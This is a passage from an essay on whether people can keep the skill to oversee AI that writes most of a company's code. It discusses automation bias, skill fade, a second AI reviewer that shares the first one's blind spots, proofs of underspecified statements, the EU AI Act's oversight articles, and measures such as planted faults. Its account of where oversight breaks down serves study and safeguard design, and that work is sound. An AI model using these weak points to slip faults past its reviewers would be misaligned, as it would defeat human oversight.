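The figures AI companies publish measure how much work AI does, but not how well people check it. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which covers an updated version of the filing, reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder had reported eight times as much for the second quarter. Either output grew more than fivefold in a few months or the two figures measure different things.

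Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. At 400 lines an hour, she would need more than 11 hours a day to read them. She has to rely on automated tests, on other AI systems or on reading only the parts that seem risky, and choosing those parts takes skill.

Some engineers have also stopped writing code themselves. One Anthropic employee quoted by The Decoder said they had not written any for about five months.

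AI generates 75 per cent of new code at Google, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25 per cent in October 2024. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but "humans remain involved". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

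This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 90 per cent figure, because an AI could write every line of a change that a person had planned, corrected and approved. The 88 per cent figure shows that people were involved in most changes, but "steering" could mean redesigning the whole approach or typing "try again". To judge the quality of oversight, a company would need to know how many faults reached its reviewers and how many they caught.

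### Reasons to take the precedents as a warning

The skills an overseer most needs seem to be among the first to fade. Pilots who were out of practice mostly kept control of the aircraft but had more trouble following procedures and keeping track of the flight. By analogy, an engineer who stops programming may remember how to write a loop long after she has lost the ability to work out why a large system is malfunctioning.

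A better AI also gives her fewer chances to practise catching mistakes. If she approves 50 changes a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious fault, she meets one about once a month. If a new model cuts the rate to one in 10,000, she meets one about once a year. She then has good reason to expect each change to be fine, and may check less carefully.

Newcomers may never learn the work they are supposed to check. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers using AI learned less about reading code and finding errors, skills they would need to supervise it, though the experiment was too short to show what happens over a career. Today's senior engineers learned to program before AI could do it for them, much as the plant operators Bainbridge wrote about in 1983 had learned their work before it was automated. If these engineers are good at catching AI's mistakes, that is little evidence that people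 who start work now will be in ten years.

These problems could make one another worse. A reviewer with little practice catches fewer faults, so the AI looks more reliable than it is, and she checks it less.

This argument is weaker because nobody has observed the whole sequence in one group of people. The evidence for each step comes from different people doing different jobs, and some of it is weak. The evidence justifies measuring how well overseers perform, but it doesn't show that they are already failing.

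### Reasons for less alarm

In classroom trials, calculators did little harm when pupils used them alongside ordinary lessons. Companies that use AI but still give newcomers plenty of unaided work may therefore avoid most of the damage. The trials are less reason for optimism about companies that give newcomers no unaided work.

People usually relearn a lost skill quickly, and many software faults leave time for that. If a weekly sales report is wrong, an engineer can spend two days relearning the code, and the main loss is her time. But if an agent is deleting customer records, she has to act in the first few minutes, when someone out of practice performs worst.

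Reviewing code is also more active than watching an autopilot. An engineer who asks why the agent chose a method, and predicts what a change will do before testing it, is practising some of the skills she needs. Reading and approving the code without doing either probably gives her much less practice.

Other tools can take over some of the checking. An automated test can try thousands of payments overnight and check each one the same way. As happened in flying, people could then become worse at catching AI's errors while fewer of those errors do damage.

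The reassuring evidence is therefore strongest for work that someone can test thoroughly and undo. It is much weaker for rare faults that cause harm before anyone notices them, and good average results can hide those faults for a long time.

### Where the comparison with older tools breaks down

Each sum a calculator does has one right answer, and a user who knows roughly what it should be can spot a large error. An autopilot set to hold 35,000 feet either holds it or doesn't. But when an AI agent writes a market analysis or redesigns a database, many results may be acceptable, and a bad one can look as polished as a good one. Checking the result may take knowledge that the overseer hoped the AI would supply.

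AI can also help with the checking. In an essay on AI agents in science, Google DeepMind describes agents that detect and correct errors as they work. This should greatly reduce ordinary mistakes. But the errors that remain are the ones the AI failed to recognise, and those may be harder for a person to spot too.

A second AI is most useful for checking the first if it makes different mistakes. Suppose one model makes 10,000 changes to a program, 100 of them faulty, and a second model reviews them and misses one fault in ten. Ten faults get through. But if neither model can detect half of the faults, those 50 get through, along with five of the others. A company that assumed the models' mistakes were independent would expect 10 faults to get through instead of 55.

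AI tools also change faster than people can get to know them. The 747 pilots had flown with much the same kind of flight computer for years. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026. An engineer who has learned that one version handles dates badly may waste time checking dates in the next and overlook its new weaknesses.

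AI progress could speed up further. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Anthropic warned in its updated filing that it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened, because the data it uses to measure progress arrive late. Research on people's skills also arrives late. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 paper, for example, tested programmers with a chat assistant based on a 2024 model.

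The comparison fails most seriously when an AI becomes better at the task than its overseer. A rusty pilot needs to regain a skill that was once good enough. But a strong amateur chess player can't tell from her own analysis whether an engine's surprising move is brilliant or a mistake, and staying in practice won't change that.

An overseer may still be able to check work that she couldn't have done, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 89 × 97 is right takes only a minute. Scientists can test an AI's proposed drug in the laboratory without following the reasoning behind it, though the test may take years. DeepMind's essay calls this validation a new bottleneck in science.

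Machine-checked proofs go furthest in reducing what people have to check themselves. The AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. People don't have to follow the argument, but someone still has to judge whether the AI proved the right statement.

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an AI proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement being proved must also require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. The proof checker can't detect this omission, because the proof of the weaker statement is correct.

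With such proofs, the overseer's work moves back from checking to specifying, where older tools provide the least evidence. She needs to be able to read a precise statement and think of the strange cases it allows. People may learn to do this partly by writing programs and proofs that go wrong, in which case some of the old practice would still be useful. That is a guess, because none of the research on calculators, GPS or autopilots tested it.

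It is also unclear how much of the older skill people need to direct an agent. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct it through complex technical work. Usage data like these can show whether a session seemed to succeed, but not whether the person would have noticed a fault the agent missed, because the data measure assisted performance.

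### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
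- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

These duties match most of the overseer's tasks, except specifying the work. The Act also names automation bias, but making people aware of the bias may do little to reduce it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions don't prevent it.

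Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two such people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Neither article requires a test of what overseers can do without the system, so an employer could train its staff and never find out whether they can spot a bad decision.

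Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations therefore need to check which date applies to their system. Article 14 would usually not apply to an engineer who uses an AI agent to write ordinary business software.

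Rules for airline pilots are more demanding, since they require both regular checks and practice at flying by hand.

AI companies have made broader commitments about their own research. Anthropic said in its updated filing that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Faisal reports that Google also intends to keep humans overseeing the process. These commitments give people the final say, but a person with full authority to stop a system may still not know when to stop it.

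### Measures that might protect oversight

Four measures have some support from research on older tools or on AI. There is no good evidence that any of them keeps people effective at overseeing AI over several years.

| Measure | Best evidence | What is an extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by hand first | Short experiments on calculators and AI assistants | That it produces better overseers years later |
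| Scheduled practice without AI | Refresher training in the army; pilots with more recent practice | That it preserves the ability to diagnose AI's mistakes |
| Planted errors | Experiments on searching for rare objects | That reviewers will catch more real errors in AI's work |
| Regular tests without AI | Simulator tests of pilots; before-and-after studies of doctors | That people who do well alone also oversee AI well |

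Learning by hand first has the most direct support, because several trials have tested AI with learners. In the Turkish school trial, a chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm done by one that gave answers. A trainee engineer could practise without giving up AI for her whole first year. She could spend 20 minutes looking for a fault before asking an assistant, or write down what she thinks is wrong and then compare it with the assistant's answer. No trial has shown how much unaided work is enough, and companies with tight deadlines will be tempted to cut it.

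Scheduled practice should concentrate on the skills most likely to fade. For an engineer, that probably means diagnosing faults in an unfamiliar part of the system rather than writing routine code. Since people can forget procedures within a month, a short session every few weeks may work better than one long session a year. Military pilots who flew just enough to stay current showed deficiencies, so minimal practice may not be enough.

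Setting the timetable with a formula from another field would be a mistake. At the average rate in Tatel's meta-analysis, someone who stopped practising for five months would lose about 0.4 standard deviations of accuracy. But that rate comes from skills that involve physical movement, and the Anthropic employee who hadn't written code for five months had presumably still been reading plenty of it.

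Planted errors help with attention more than with skill. Airport security systems insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener that the weapon wasn't real. One reason to do this is that people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 per cent of those that appeared in one image in 100.

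A software company could do the same by slipping known faults into the changes its engineers review. This would also let it estimate their detection rate, which companies seldom know. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, her detection rate is about 60 per cent, though with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. If she also caught six real faults over the same period, there were probably about ten in total, so she probably missed about four.

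That estimate assumes the real faults were as easy to find as the planted ones, which may not be true. People tend to plant the kinds of mistakes they already know, while a new model may make different ones. The company also has to remove every planted fault before customers use the software. Even frequent targets don't guarantee attention, as the monitoring pilots' missed callouts show.

Regular tests without AI are useful mainly for showing whether a skill is fading while there is still time to respond. They provide a little practice but don't otherwise protect the skill. As in research, detecting a decline requires testing people before they start relying on AI and comparing them with people who use it less.

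A test of an engineer's skills has to match her job. It could give her a system with a hidden fault and take away the AI that built it, but let her keep the other tools she would have in a real failure. This would be more useful than asking her to write a program from scratch, which is a skill she may no longer need. Warning a randomly chosen half of the engineers that there is a fault would help show whether the company should improve their attention or pay for more training.
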